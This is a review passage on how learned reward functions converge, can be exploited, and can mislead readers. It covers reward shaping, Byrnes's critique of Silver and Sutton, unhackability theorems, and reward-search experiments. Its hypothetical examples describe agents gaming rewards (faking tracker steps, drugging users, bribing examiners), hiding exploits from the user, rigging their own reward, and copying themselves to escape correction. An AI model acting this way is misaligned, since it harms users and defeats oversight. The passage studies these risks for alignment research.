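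The theorems provide little information about drift. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm* proves a guarantee for the best reward found so far, and Gaur and colleagues prove one for a reward picked at random from the run. Either guarantee can hold even if the reward changes a good deal during the run. The Hessian-free algorithm also shrinks the outer step size towards zero, faster than the inner step size, so the reward eventually almost stops changing. This is unsuitable for a reward that has to keep up with a user's changing wishes.

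The reward can be bad even when the outer gradient is small, because a small gradient shows only that the outer loop is near a stationary point, which may be a local optimum or a flat region. In the two-action example with $\kappa=0.1$ and $\eta=-1$, the outer gradient is about 0.0005, which is close to convergence by the theorems' measure, but the agent picks the wrong action more than 99.99% of the time.

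Finally, the theorems take the outer objective as given. If the values 1 and 0 in the example were ratings from users who prefer flattery to accuracy, the derivation would still hold and the outer loop would converge just as fast.

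## Theoretical arguments about exploitation and interpretation

The convergence theorems describe how quickly an outer loop settles, but not what kind of reward it settles on. People may misinterpret that reward, and the agent may find ways to exploit it.

### Different rewards with the same best policy

A robot starts in the first of two rooms. It can leave by a side door, which earns a reward of 5 and ends the episode, or walk into the second room. From there it can walk back or go to a charging station, which earns 10 and ends the episode. Moving between the rooms earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the side door is worth 5 and the charging station is worth $0+0.9\times10=9$, so the best policy is to go to the charging station. The table compares this reward function with another one.

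| Move | Original reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Leave by the side door | 5 | 1 |
| First room to second room | 0 | 14 |
| Second room back to first | 0 | −16.4 |
| Second room to charging station | 10 | −10 |

Under the altered reward, the side door is worth 1 and the charging station is worth $14+0.9\times(-10)=5$, so the best policy is still to go and charge, by the same margin of 4. Yet someone who saw only the right-hand column would probably conclude that the designer wants the robot in the second room and away from the charging station.

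The altered reward is an example of potential-based shaping, a method due to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds to the reward for every move from $s$ to $s'$

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here the potentials are 4 for the first room, 20 for the second and 0 for the end of the episode. Entering the second room therefore adds $0.9\times20-4=14$, and reaching the charging station adds $0-20$. Over a whole episode the additions cancel, except for the potential of the starting state:

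$$\sum_{t}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every policy loses the same 4 points, so the ranking of policies does not change.

The cancellation depends on the penalty for walking back. If the designer gave a bonus of 14 for each entry into the second room without that penalty, the robot could walk back and forth forever and earn about 74, compared with 23 for entering once and then charging. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of reward shaping to rewards that lack the potential form.

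Their guarantee assumes a Markov decision process, an environment in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. They also prove a converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward except multiplying all rewards by a positive number may make a worse policy look best.

The guarantee covers the best policy, but an agent that is still learning can behave very differently under the two rewards. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora showed how this works for agents that learn action values, as the grid-world agent does. An agent that receives the shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives the original reward but starts with the potentials as its initial estimates. For the robot, shaping has the same effect as initial estimates of 4 for the first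 room and 20 for the second.

This limits what anyone can infer from the individual values in a learned reward. Good potentials speed up learning, which raises the lifetime return, so a learned reward may well contain shaping terms as well as the terms that define the task. A large value may mark something the task requires or only a useful intermediate step. Comparing the returns of whole behaviours is more informative, because shaping doesn't change the difference in return between two policies that start in the same state. This is why the charging station scores 4 more than the side door in both columns.

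*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result of Ng and colleagues to the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies of a task. Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the reward is used. Suppose the charging station lies to the east, and a third reward gives +1 for each step east, −1 for each step west and 0 for the side door. Charging is also the best policy under this reward in this building. If someone later moves the station to the west side of the first room, the original reward and its shaped version still make charging the best policy, but a robot trained on the third reward walks east. All three rewards produce the same behaviour in the original building, so observing a trained robot there does not reveal which of them it was trained on.

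A cautious designer could restrict the outer loop to adjusting potentials. If the agent found the best policy, that policy would then also be best under the designer's own reward, whatever the outer loop had learned. This restriction does not protect against flaws in the designer's reward. It also does not fit the proposal by Silver and Sutton, in which the learned network must define the task, not just speed up learning.

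### Byrnes's objection to tuning

In Silver and Sutton's proposal, user feedback tunes a network that combines signals from the world into a reward. Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, objects that even a better tuning method cannot help if every available reward is bad. He pictures a small learning system inside the reward function, though he stresses that he may have misread their essay. The user trains this system with "good" and "bad" buttons, and it sets the weights on perhaps 100 measurements, such as the user's body mass index or a company's profits. If a capable agent would exploit the reward at every setting of the weights, the space of settings is what Byrnes calls a "100-dimensional snake pit".

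The conclusion follows if every reward in the family is exploitable, a premise Byrnes supports with examples. An agent rewarded for the user's steps could attach the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker. An agent rewarded for sleep could drug the user, and one rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. If the reward includes the user's feedback, the agent could force the user to give good feedback. Byrnes invites readers to write down any reward function and offers to find the loophole. This challenge does not prove that every reward function has one, and a small example helps to show when the challenge succeeds.

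Suppose a fitness assistant earns $w_1$ points for each recorded step and $w_2$ points for each minute the user's heart rate is raised. The outer loop adjusts the two weights in response to the user. The assistant is meant to get the user to go for a walk.

| Action | Steps | Heart-rate minutes | Steps only | $w_1=1$, $w_2=2$ | Smaller of the two signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 5 | 4 | 5 | 13 | 4 |
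| Rest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shake the tracker | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Give a stimulant | 0 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Shake and give a stimulant | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 10 |

At first the agent can only choose between walking, resting and shaking the tracker. If the reward counts only steps, shaking earns the most reward, however large $w_1$ is. Walking earns more than shaking when $5w_1+4w_2>10w_1$, or when $w_2$ is more than 1.25 times $w_1$. The weights $w_1=1$ and $w_2=2$ satisfy this. If the user notices the shaking and complains, the outer loop can raise $w_2$ until the agent prefers walking. This is the kind of correction that Silver and Sutton describe, and it works when the agent has only these three actions.

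Suppose that the agent can also slip the user a stimulant. To beat the stimulant, walking needs $5w_1+4w_2>10w_2$, so $w_2$ must be less than about 0.83 times $w_1$. No positive weights satisfy both conditions, because an agent that shakes the tracker half the time and gives the stimulant the other half averages (5, 5), which is at least as good as walking on both signals. At least one of the two tricks must therefore score at least as well as walking. Negative weights don't help either, because they make resting or one of the tricks better than walking. In this case Byrnes is right about the whole family, and feedback on the weights cannot fix the problem.

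A different family of reward functions can rank walking highest. If the reward is the smaller of the two signals, walking scores 4 and everything else scores 0. A neural network can represent this rule, though a weighted sum cannot, so a more flexible reward answers this version of the objection.

The answer fails once the agent can shake the tracker and give the stimulant together, which produces (10, 10). Any reward that rises with both signals is higher for this result than for walking. Penalizing suspiciously high readings, so that the reward peaks at exactly (5, 4), prevents this only until the agent can produce (5, 4) by shaking gently and giving a small dose. No function of these two signals can then distinguish the trick from walking. The reward needs another signal, such as the user's location, which the agent may also learn to falsify.

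The central question in the dispute is therefore whether the family contains a reward that ranks the intended behaviour above every other action available to the agent. The answer depends on the agent as much as on the reward. An app that can only send messages may never be able to shake a tracker. But Silver and Sutton want agents that act widely in the digital and physical world, and each new ability adds actions that the reward has to rank correctly.

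Their proposal allows a more flexible reward than 100 weights would, since the network takes in the agent's interactions with both the user and the environment. They could also reply that no single reward has to be safe against every possible action, as long as the outer loop corrects each exploit soon after the agent finds it. On a Google DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver repeated the essay's paperclip example but added that he did not claim to have the answers and that the problem needed an enormous amount of research. Sutton replied to Byrnes on X, and Byrnes responded there in a thread.

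Byrnes grants that developers already train an agent, watch what it does, and change the reward if they dislike the result, and he expects this to keep working for some time. He argues that it will fail once agents plan well enough to treat correction as an obstacle. Such an agent might hide what it is doing or copy itself to another computer, and the outer loop would then get no signal that something was wrong. In the fitness example, the agent would shake the tracker only while the user was asleep.

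His argument applies mainly to future agents that get nearly all of their behaviour from reinforcement learning. He thinks that today's language models get theirs mostly from human text, and that their apparent niceness is some evidence that they are actually nice. He also believes that a reward that can't be exploited probably exists. *Reward Function Design* discusses rewards that depend on what an agent is thinking as well as what it does, and he suspects that the human brain uses rewards of this kind for social and moral motives. His premise therefore covers only the families of rewards that people know how to build. A short-term reward, such as one for the user's fitness over the next hour, might remove the incentive for elaborate schemes, but he points out that it would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

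Byrnes also raises a problem that would remain even with a safe reward. Many agents choose plans using a learned estimate of future reward, called a value function, which can be wrong in unfamiliar situations. Researchers call the result goal misgeneralization. His example is a person who refuses an addictive drug they have never tried because their value function rates it as bad, even though the drug would be highly rewarding. An AI agent may likewise pursue something other than what its reward function favors, so a person who understood the learned reward perfectly could still mispredict the agent. Experience usually corrects the value function afterwards, but Byrnes notes that the correction comes too late if the agent's plan was to escape or to edit the reward function.

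### Unhackable rewards

Byrnes argues from examples, but there is also a general theorem on whether one reward can safely stand in for another. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a true reward with a proxy, the reward that the agent trains on. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy $\pi$ under the proxy and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected return under the true reward. The pair is *hackable* on a set of policies $\Pi$ if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

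$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then increases the proxy reward but decreases the true reward. If no such policies exist, the pair of reward functions is *unhackable*.

Their main example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen together, while the true reward ranks them the other way. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and ignores the kitchen is unhackable, because it never reverses the true ranking of two policies, though it misses some differences between them.

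That last result holds only if the robot makes a fixed choice about each room. Suppose it can also choose at random. Cleaning only the attic, with probability 0.6, scores 0.6 on both rewards. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic with probability 0.5 scores 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward. The worse policy scores higher on the proxy, so the pair is now hackable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the agent may use any random policy, an unhackable pair must either rank all policies identically or include a trivial reward, one that gives every policy the same return. This is because expected return is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. For each reward, one direction of change in these frequencies raises the return fastest. When the directions for two rewards differ, some small change in the policy raises one return and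 lowers the other, and an agent that can adjust its behaviour slightly in every direction can make that change. The shaped reward in the robot's corridor meets the condition because it ranks all policies as the original does. Any positive $\eta$ in the two-action example used for the outer gradient also meets it, but only because behaviour there can change along a single line, towards A or towards B.

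Considering only near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not help, because both sets still allow small adjustments in every direction. For a finite list of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that if at least two policies behave differently, any true reward has some non-trivial proxy that is unhackable without ranking the policies identically. There may be few such proxies. For example, in one environment with two states and two actions, the agent has four deterministic policies, which form six pairs. For any ranking of the four that a reward can produce, a non-trivial proxy can treat only two of the six pairs as equal without disturbing the rest of the ranking. The policies available to a neural network that outputs action probabilities do not form a finite list, so the result does not cover them.

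The theorem assumes finite numbers of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. The recurrent reward of Zheng and colleagues depends on the agent's whole lifetime, so the theorem covers it only if the state includes the entire history. The theorem also compares two fixed rewards, whereas an outer loop keeps changing the proxy. Every non-trivial version of the proxy is still hackable unless it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, so in practice adaptation can at best keep the agent away from policies that the two rewards rank differently.

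A hackable reward need not lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues say their definition of hackability is arguably too strict, because it also counts policies that score badly on the proxy reward but well on the true one. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, which they consider unlikely. The dangerous cases are those that training reaches, and experiments on overoptimization measure these directly. Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting and checking the policy before deployment. Silver and Sutton's agents would continue to learn after deployment, so a single check beforehand would not be enough.

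*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) gives a less strict definition. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under that policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it gets less true reward than the base policy.

The fitness agent shows how the two definitions differ. Suppose there is no stimulant, the true reward is 1 for walking and 0 for anything else, and the base policy walks half the time and rests the other half, for a true return of 0.5. Under the base policy, steps correlate perfectly with the true reward, but the best policy for steps is to shake the tracker, which has a true return of 0. A reward for steps alone is therefore hackable in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense. A reward with weights 1 and 2 is not, because its best policy is to walk. It is still hackable by Skalse and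 colleagues' definition, because switching from the base policy to constant shaking raises the learned return from 6.5 to 10 while the true return falls from 0.5 to 0. An agent trained on this reward will walk if it finds the best policy, but it will keep shaking the tracker if it discovers that first and stops exploring.

The weaker definition makes it possible to prove that a reward function can be repaired. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under the conditions of its theorem, the reward it repairs is not hackable in the sense of Laidlaw and colleagues. An agent that fully optimizes the repaired reward therefore does no worse than the base policy. This minimum is useful, but it may be modest if the base policy is poor.

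### Agents that influence their own reward

In all of these results, the agent takes the reward as given. When learning and feedback happen at the same time, the agent's actions can also affect which reward it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses this case with the example of a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer. Becoming a banker is easy and gives a reward of 10 if the child has learned to value banking, while becoming a doctor gives a reward of 1 if the child has learned to value medicine.

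A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. It is *unriggable* if the agent cannot change the reward that it will learn on average. In symbols, let $h$ be the complete history of actions and observations, and let $e(h)$ be the average of the reward functions that the process might select after $h$. The process is unriggable if

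$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\,e(h)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$, both at the start and after any partial history. Otherwise it is *riggable*. The same conversation can fall into any of these classes, depending on what the parents will answer:

- If both parents always agree, and the child does not know on what, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either parent reveals the same fact.
- If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child decides the outcome by choosing whom to ask.
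- If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the process is unriggable, because the chance of "banker" is one half either way. But it is influenceable, since the choice of parent settles the matter whenever the two would disagree.

Armstrong and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on a small grid version of this story. Money lies one step north of the start and a stethoscope one step south, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. In one test both parents would say "doctor", and the agent's learning process took this into account. Until the agent asks, its reward weights the two careers equally, so going straight to the money gives $\tfrac12\times10-0.1=4.9$ under this reward. Asking would make medicine its only goal and reduce its total to less than 1, so the agent learned not to ask. Under the correct reward, it received −0.1, while an agent with an uninfluenceable process went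 to the stethoscope and received 0.9.

A riggable process can also make an agent choose something that is worse under every reward function it might learn. If the mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother carries a 1-point penalty, the child still asks her, because $10-1=9$ is more than the 1 point it can get after asking the father. Yet the penalty makes asking the mother worse under both the banker's reward and the doctor's reward. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process can produce this behaviour after a suitable relabelling of its rewards, and that no unriggable process can.

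An agent can still gain by manipulating its reward function when the learning process is unriggable. In one example, a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, but the program can first swap the two reward functions, so that each side is rewarded when its opponent wins. The swap leaves the average reward function unchanged, so the process is unriggable. The program still makes the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues also prove that any unriggable process has the same expected rewards as an uninfluenceable one defined over a large enough set of possible environments.

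These theorems assume interactions of a fixed length and an agent that knows the relevant probabilities. Most importantly, they assume that the agent maximizes the reward it will have learned by the end, so it considers how its actions will change that reward. Many of the agents trained on adapted rewards do not plan this way. They update on the current reward and treat it as fixed, which removes the explicit incentive to influence it. Training may still favour influence by accident, a possibility studied in experiments on hidden incentives. An assistant that plans over months while its user's feedback adjusts the reward fits the theorems' assumptions much better.

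Even the scale of the reward matters for an agent of this kind. Suppose the fitness agent, again without the stimulant, earns 10 by shaking the tracker under the weights 1 and 0. If the user sees this and objects, and the outer loop moves to the weights 1 and 2, the agent can earn 13 by walking, so it has no reason to prevent the objection. If the outer loop instead moves to 0.5 and 1, walking is still the best action, with 6.5 points against 5 for shaking. But 6.5 is less than the 10 the agent earns under the uncorrected reward, so it does better by hiding the tracker from the user. Multiplying a reward by a positive number is harmless when the reward is fixed, but it can create an incentive to deceive when the agent can affect which reward it gets.

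Armstrong and colleagues remark that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, "it will almost certainly be riggable". This is their judgement rather than a theorem, but Silver and Sutton propose exactly this kind of process. Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to make the reward depend on what would have happened under some default policy. An agent told to maximize the reward that someone will write down in an hour can write it down itself. If the agent is instead told to maximize the reward that the person would have written had it never been switched on, it gains nothing by interfering with what the person writes.

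Designers can in principle change any learning process in this way, but they must first define precisely what counts as asking, answering or writing something down. The change also removes much of the benefit of live correction. A user who objects to a shaken tracker is reacting to something the agent did, and would not have objected if the agent had been switched off.

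## Search experiments over rewards that people can read

An outer loop that searches through candidate rewards, as in the hungry-thirsty world, needs no gradients, only a final score from the inner learner. A candidate can therefore be a table, a formula or a piece of code, and a person can read the winning reward. In these experiments, though, reading it was often a poor guide to what agents trained on it would do. Search also quickly takes a lot of computation, because the number of candidates multiplies with every value the designer leaves open.

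### Every reward in a table

The hungry-thirsty world has four reward numbers, and Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 combinations of values between −1 and 1. Each agent lived for 75,000 steps, with food and water in two randomly chosen corners. The best reward was this one:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The top row matters more than the bottom row because the agent is hungry most of the time. When the agent is hungry, being thirsty as well lowers its reward by 0.04 per step, and this small difference sends it back and forth between food and water. The bottom row is misleading because it gives a fed agent twice as much reward for being thirsty, which makes thirst look like a goal. The agent cannot aim for this 1.0 state, because it can eat only when it is not thirsty and so gets there only if thirst happens to return just after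 a meal.

The size of the thirst penalty also matters. For each penalty, Singh and colleagues plotted the highest fitness that any reward with that penalty achieved. Only a narrow range of penalties beat the best hunger-only reward, and fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04. A large penalty fails for a reason that is clearest in the extreme case, where the reward for being hungry but not thirsty is 1, the maximum. An agent that stands at the water and drinks on every step then always gets the maximum, so it gains nothing by walking to the food.

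Among rewards that depend only on hunger, the sign of the reward also made a difference. The obvious reward copies the fitness count, so it gives zero for hunger. Singh and colleagues call this kind *simple fitness-based*, while their *fitness-based* rewards can give any value to hunger and to its absence. Both kinds can express the same preference, because adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged in a world without episodes. Singh and colleagues suspect that the simple kind did so poorly because it cannot give hunger a negative reward.

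A negative reward for hunger helps because the agent's value estimates start near zero. The estimate for each action it tries while hungry then drops below zero, so untried actions look better and the agent explores. Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and initial estimates makes this exact. With a discount factor of 0.99, subtracting 0.005 from every reward has the same effect as starting every estimate 0.5 higher. The sign of the hunger reward therefore partly reflects the agent's initial estimates, and an agent with higher initial estimates could do without a negative reward.

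### Two boxes of food

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, describes more fully a second world from the 2009 paper, a grid with boxes in two of its four corners. A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens a box, it is half-open for one step, during which the agent can eat. The box is then fully open and the food escapes. An open box closes with probability 0.1 per step. Fitness is the number of meals.

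The reward has seven values, and the search covered 54,000 combinations. In one condition the boxes contained food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half. The winning rewards were:

| Agent and boxes | Food throughout | Food in second half only |
|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one open and one closed | 0.3 | 0.3 |
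| Hungry, one half-open and one open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open and one closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one open and one closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Among hungry states, both rewards favour those with a half-open box, although opening a box adds nothing to fitness. In the second condition, the agents therefore opened empty boxes for 10,000 steps and could eat as soon as food appeared. Agents trained on the best fitness-based reward still had to learn that opening boxes leads to food.

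A reader could predict from the table that agents will open boxes, but not as easily that they will run back and forth between the two boxes and eat from both. Agents on the best fitness-based reward instead mostly wait at one box for it to close. In hindsight, the first two rows give agents a reason to run, because a meal earns more reward when the other box is open, and that box is more likely to be open if the agent has just come from it. But whether running is worthwhile depends on timing, which the table doesn't show. An open box takes ten steps to close on average, and walking between the boxes takes fewer.

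Under some other candidate rewards, agents kept both boxes open even more often than under the winner, but didn't take the time to eat. The researchers could see this because they recorded how often the boxes were open as well as how many meals the agents ate. The search rejected these rewards automatically because the selection score counted only meals. Meals were also exactly what the experimenters wanted, so agents could not exploit the score.

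Some reward was almost certain to beat the fitness signal in these experiments. The candidates included the fitness-based rewards, so the true best candidate could not do worse than those. The winning reward's content and its margin over the fitness-based rewards are therefore more informative than the fact that it won.

### A reward for a planner with no memory

The margin was largest in a third experiment. A simulated bird lives on a three-by-three grid divided into three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird can't see a worm until it reaches the worm's square.

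The inner learner is a planner that counts how often each action led to each outcome, treats the resulting frequencies as the true probabilities, and computes the best policy for this model after every step. It assumes that its current observation contains everything relevant, so it cannot infer that a corridor it has just searched is empty. Singh and colleagues write that the model "hallucinates" food where the bird found some before.

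The candidate rewards had two terms:

$$r(s,a)=\beta_F\,\phi_F(s)+\beta_c\Big(1-\frac{1}{c(s,a)}\Big)$$

Here $\phi_F$ is 1 when the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of steps since it last took action $a$ in state $s$. The second term gives a larger reward for actions the bird has not taken recently. The outer loop searched over the two weights and scored each pair by the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps, averaged over 200 lives.

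| Reward | $\beta_F$ | $\beta_c$ | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worms only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| No reward, random moves | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

Under the best reward, the bird gets $0.989\times0.9\approx0.89$ for an action it last took ten steps ago, about six times what it gets for eating a worm. This bird eats more than 370 times as many worms as one rewarded only for eating them, which usually gets stuck and does far worse than random movement. Someone who saw only the weights might wrongly conclude that the designer wanted the bird to wander and hardly cared whether it ate.

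The large bonus for variety makes up for the planner's missing memory. Singh and colleagues note that a simple fitness-based reward would be enough for an agent with plenty of time, a stationary environment, and a learning method and state representation that guarantee convergence. Potential-based shaping could not have stopped the agent from getting stuck, because it preserves the policy that looks best to the planner, which is the policy that gets the agent stuck here.

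The winning reward was not tested with a better planner. A better planner would probably pursue the variety bonus more effectively, even when that meant eating fewer worms than it could. So a reward found by search can fail to transfer because the new learner is more capable than the old one.

### From tables to programs

The grid-world experiments used only a few features and a coarse set of values, so it was possible to list all the candidates. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) instead used genetic programming, which keeps a population of programs, scores each one, and builds the next generation by altering and recombining the better ones. Each program computed a reward from the state, and its score was the fitness of agents trained on that reward in the hungry-thirsty world.

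Evolution with only hunger and thirst as inputs found a reward that beat the best one from the 2009 search, because it could use values between the points of the 2009 grid. Adding the agent's position enlarged the search space but led to a slightly better reward after about ten generations. Niekum also added two or four irrelevant inputs, which were random integers from 0 to 4. They slowed evolution relatively little, which suggests that it found rewards that didn't depend on them.

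*Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010), a longer article, lists three situations in which such a search may be particularly useful: when environments vary, when an environment changes over time, and when agents have short lives. In each, an agent may have too little relevant experience to learn well from fitness alone. According to the article's entry in a genetic programming bibliography, the gains look slight in the static case and larger when the environment changes or lives are short.

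Singh and colleagues scored every combination in their grid, so they could show how fitness changes as the thirst penalty grows. An evolutionary search over programs samples only part of its space, so it doesn't provide the same full comparison. Niekum's short paper also doesn't print any of the evolved programs, so readers can't check whether they express the same balance between food and water.

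In *Meta-learning Curiosity Algorithms*, Alet and colleagues (2020) searched for short programs that compute an exploration bonus. One of the best programs trains a network to predict the agent's action from its current state, and rewards the agent when the prediction changes sharply from one state to the next. A person can read the program in a minute, but its effect takes longer to work out. The network learns to imitate the agent's policy, so the agent gets the largest bonus when it moves between states where it tends to take different actions. The winning programs did about as well as published curiosity methods, or better, in environments unlike the grid used for the search, including simulated robots.

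Jaderberg and colleagues (2019) evolved rewards inside a population of agents that played Capture the Flag in a three-dimensional video game. Winning is a rare and late signal, so each agent also had its own reward weights for events such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. The outer loop copied stronger agents over weaker ones and randomly changed some of the copied settings, including these weights. This selection guards against one kind of exploitation, because an agent that collects tags but loses matches will eventually be replaced. The weights are easy to read, but they are a weaker guide to how an agent plays than they seem, because the effect of each weight depends on teammates and opponents that are also changing.

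### Evolution through births and deaths

The outer loop does not need an explicit score at all. In a simulation by Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, agents move around a two-dimensional world, gain energy by eating, and lose it by moving and merely by living. Agents with little energy die sooner, and agents with more energy have more children. A child starts with a random policy and inherits its parent's reward weights with small mutations. The reward has two terms:

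$$r=w_{\text{food}}\,n+0.01\,w_{\text{act}}\,|a|$$

where $n$ is the number of food items the agent has just eaten and $|a|$ is the strength of its movement. The weights started near zero, and the simulation ran for about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations.

In all five runs the food weight became positive, usually above 4. Kanagawa and Doya expected the movement weight to become negative because movement uses energy. It became slightly negative in three runs but strongly positive in the other two. They suspect that a reward for movement helps newborn agents, which have not yet learned where food comes from, but makes agents that have learned this waste energy. If so, the positive weight makes up for an early weakness of the learner, as the variety bonus did for the bird.

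The evolved reward weight for poisonous food became positive in most runs, even though eating it reduces an agent's energy. The agents survived, with a larger weight for normal food, but someone reading the reward would expect them to seek out poison and perhaps die out. For food with little nutritional value, the weights ranged from clearly negative to positive, although eating it always provided some energy. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a negative weight may help agents concentrate on better food.

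Over time, the weights for normal food, which mattered most for survival, settled, while those for poor and poisonous food diverged between runs. This instability was confined to the outer loop, because each agent kept the same reward for life.

A readable number may therefore reflect strong selection or almost none. In a smaller world with denser food, agents lived for about 120,000 steps on average, compared with 6,300 in the standard world, and their weights changed little. The paper attributes this to weak selection, because food was so easy to find. It also compares the evolved weights from the standard world with a random walk that used the same mutations, to separate selection from chance. Few search experiments include such a check. Without one, a person may read a preference into a number that selection did not shape.

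### Reward code from a language model

In *Eureka* (2023), Ma and colleagues used a language model to write the candidates. The model receives a description of the task and the source code of the environment, but no reward template. A separate function $F$ measures how well a trained agent does the task. Each cycle has three steps:

1. The language model writes several reward functions as code.
2. An agent trains on each reward, and $F$ scores the result.
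3. The system adds the best reward and feedback about its training to the prompt, and the model writes the next batch.

After a fixed number of cycles, the system returns the highest-scoring reward from any round. It repeats the cycle because the first code may not run, or may run but train a poor agent. The feedback includes how each term of the reward changed during training, so the model can correct specific faults, for example by dropping or rescaling a term that had no effect, instead of mutating the code at random.

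Ma and colleagues tested the method on 29 simulated tasks, mostly in robotics, and its rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of them. Reward code is easy to inspect because its terms usually have descriptive names. But many of the generated rewards correlated only weakly with the experts' rewards, and a few that correlated negatively still trained better agents than the experts' rewards did. Judging candidates by their resemblance to an expert's reward would therefore have ruled out some of the best ones.

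Selection depends entirely on $F$. Suppose that $F$ measures how far a robot's body travels and that one reward teaches the robot to throw itself forward and fall. That reward may win the round, and *Eureka* would then include it in the next prompt as the example to improve. The code might contain only ordinary terms for speed and effort, so someone would have to watch the robot to notice the problem.

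### Reward weights for robots in changed conditions

In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026) use a second set of environments to choose the reward. Simulated robots trained under one set of physical conditions often fail when their mass or the floor's friction changes. The researchers assume the outer loop can obtain scores from other conditions but no record of what happened there. Their example is an agent that looks for weaknesses in a client's private network, where the client reveals only a final score.

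The learned reward is the robot's original reward plus a weighted sum of its sensor readings and motor commands. In each generation, an evolution strategy called CMA-ES draws 60 sets of weights from a bell-shaped distribution, and an agent trains on each set for 81,920 steps under normal physics. The agent's score is the average *original* reward it earns in 25 environments where two physical properties, such as mass and friction, range from a tenth to three times their normal values. CMA-ES then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the highest-ranking weights. All 60 agents in the next generation start with the best agent's policy. The search runs for up to 100 generations.

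The table gives average scores over five runs in 100 test environments not used for training or selection. The last column is for domain randomization, in which an agent trains directly in the normal environment and the 25 others.

| Task | Original reward | Evolved reward | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 527 | 927 | 907 |
| Hopper | 622 | 1,674 | 1,260 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,563 | 3,992 | 4,956 |
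| Ant | 2,155 | 2,566 | 2,741 |

None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for eight comparisons, which required a $p$-value below 0.00625. But with five runs per method, the smallest possible $p$-value from the rank test is $2/252\approx0.0079$, so no result could have met that threshold. The pendulum and hopper tasks both reached this minimum, which means every run with an evolved reward beat every run with the original one. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for those two results.

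It is less clear whether the evolved reward caused the improvement. A full search trains agents for about 490 million steps, compared with 30 million for the baseline, and repeatedly keeps the best of 60 policies. Even if all 60 agents trained on the same reward, their policies would differ by chance, and keeping the best one each time could make later generations more robust. Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge this and propose a control experiment, not yet run, that would repeat the same selection with the original reward.

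The outer loop did not converge either. The scores levelled off, but the distribution of weights stayed wide. Usaratniwart and colleagues attribute this to the short training runs, which often misrank the candidates because the agents haven't finished learning. Longer runs would rank them more accurately but might make the policies overfit to normal physics. The researchers don't interpret the final weights, and the lack of convergence makes any interpretation doubtful, even though the formula is only a weighted sum.

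The search included safeguards against candidates that score well by luck. Each generation used new initial positions, which were the same for all 60 candidates. It inherited from the best policy of the previous generation rather than the best ever recorded, because a record score may be a fluke. Scores in the selection and test environments rose together, with no sign that the policies had specialized to the 25 selection environments. On a wider grid of conditions, the policies mostly still worked when one of the two varied properties exceeded three times its normal value, but did much worse when both did.

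These checks can reveal overfitting to particular environments, but they would miss a flaw in the original reward, because that reward is used for both selection and test scoring.

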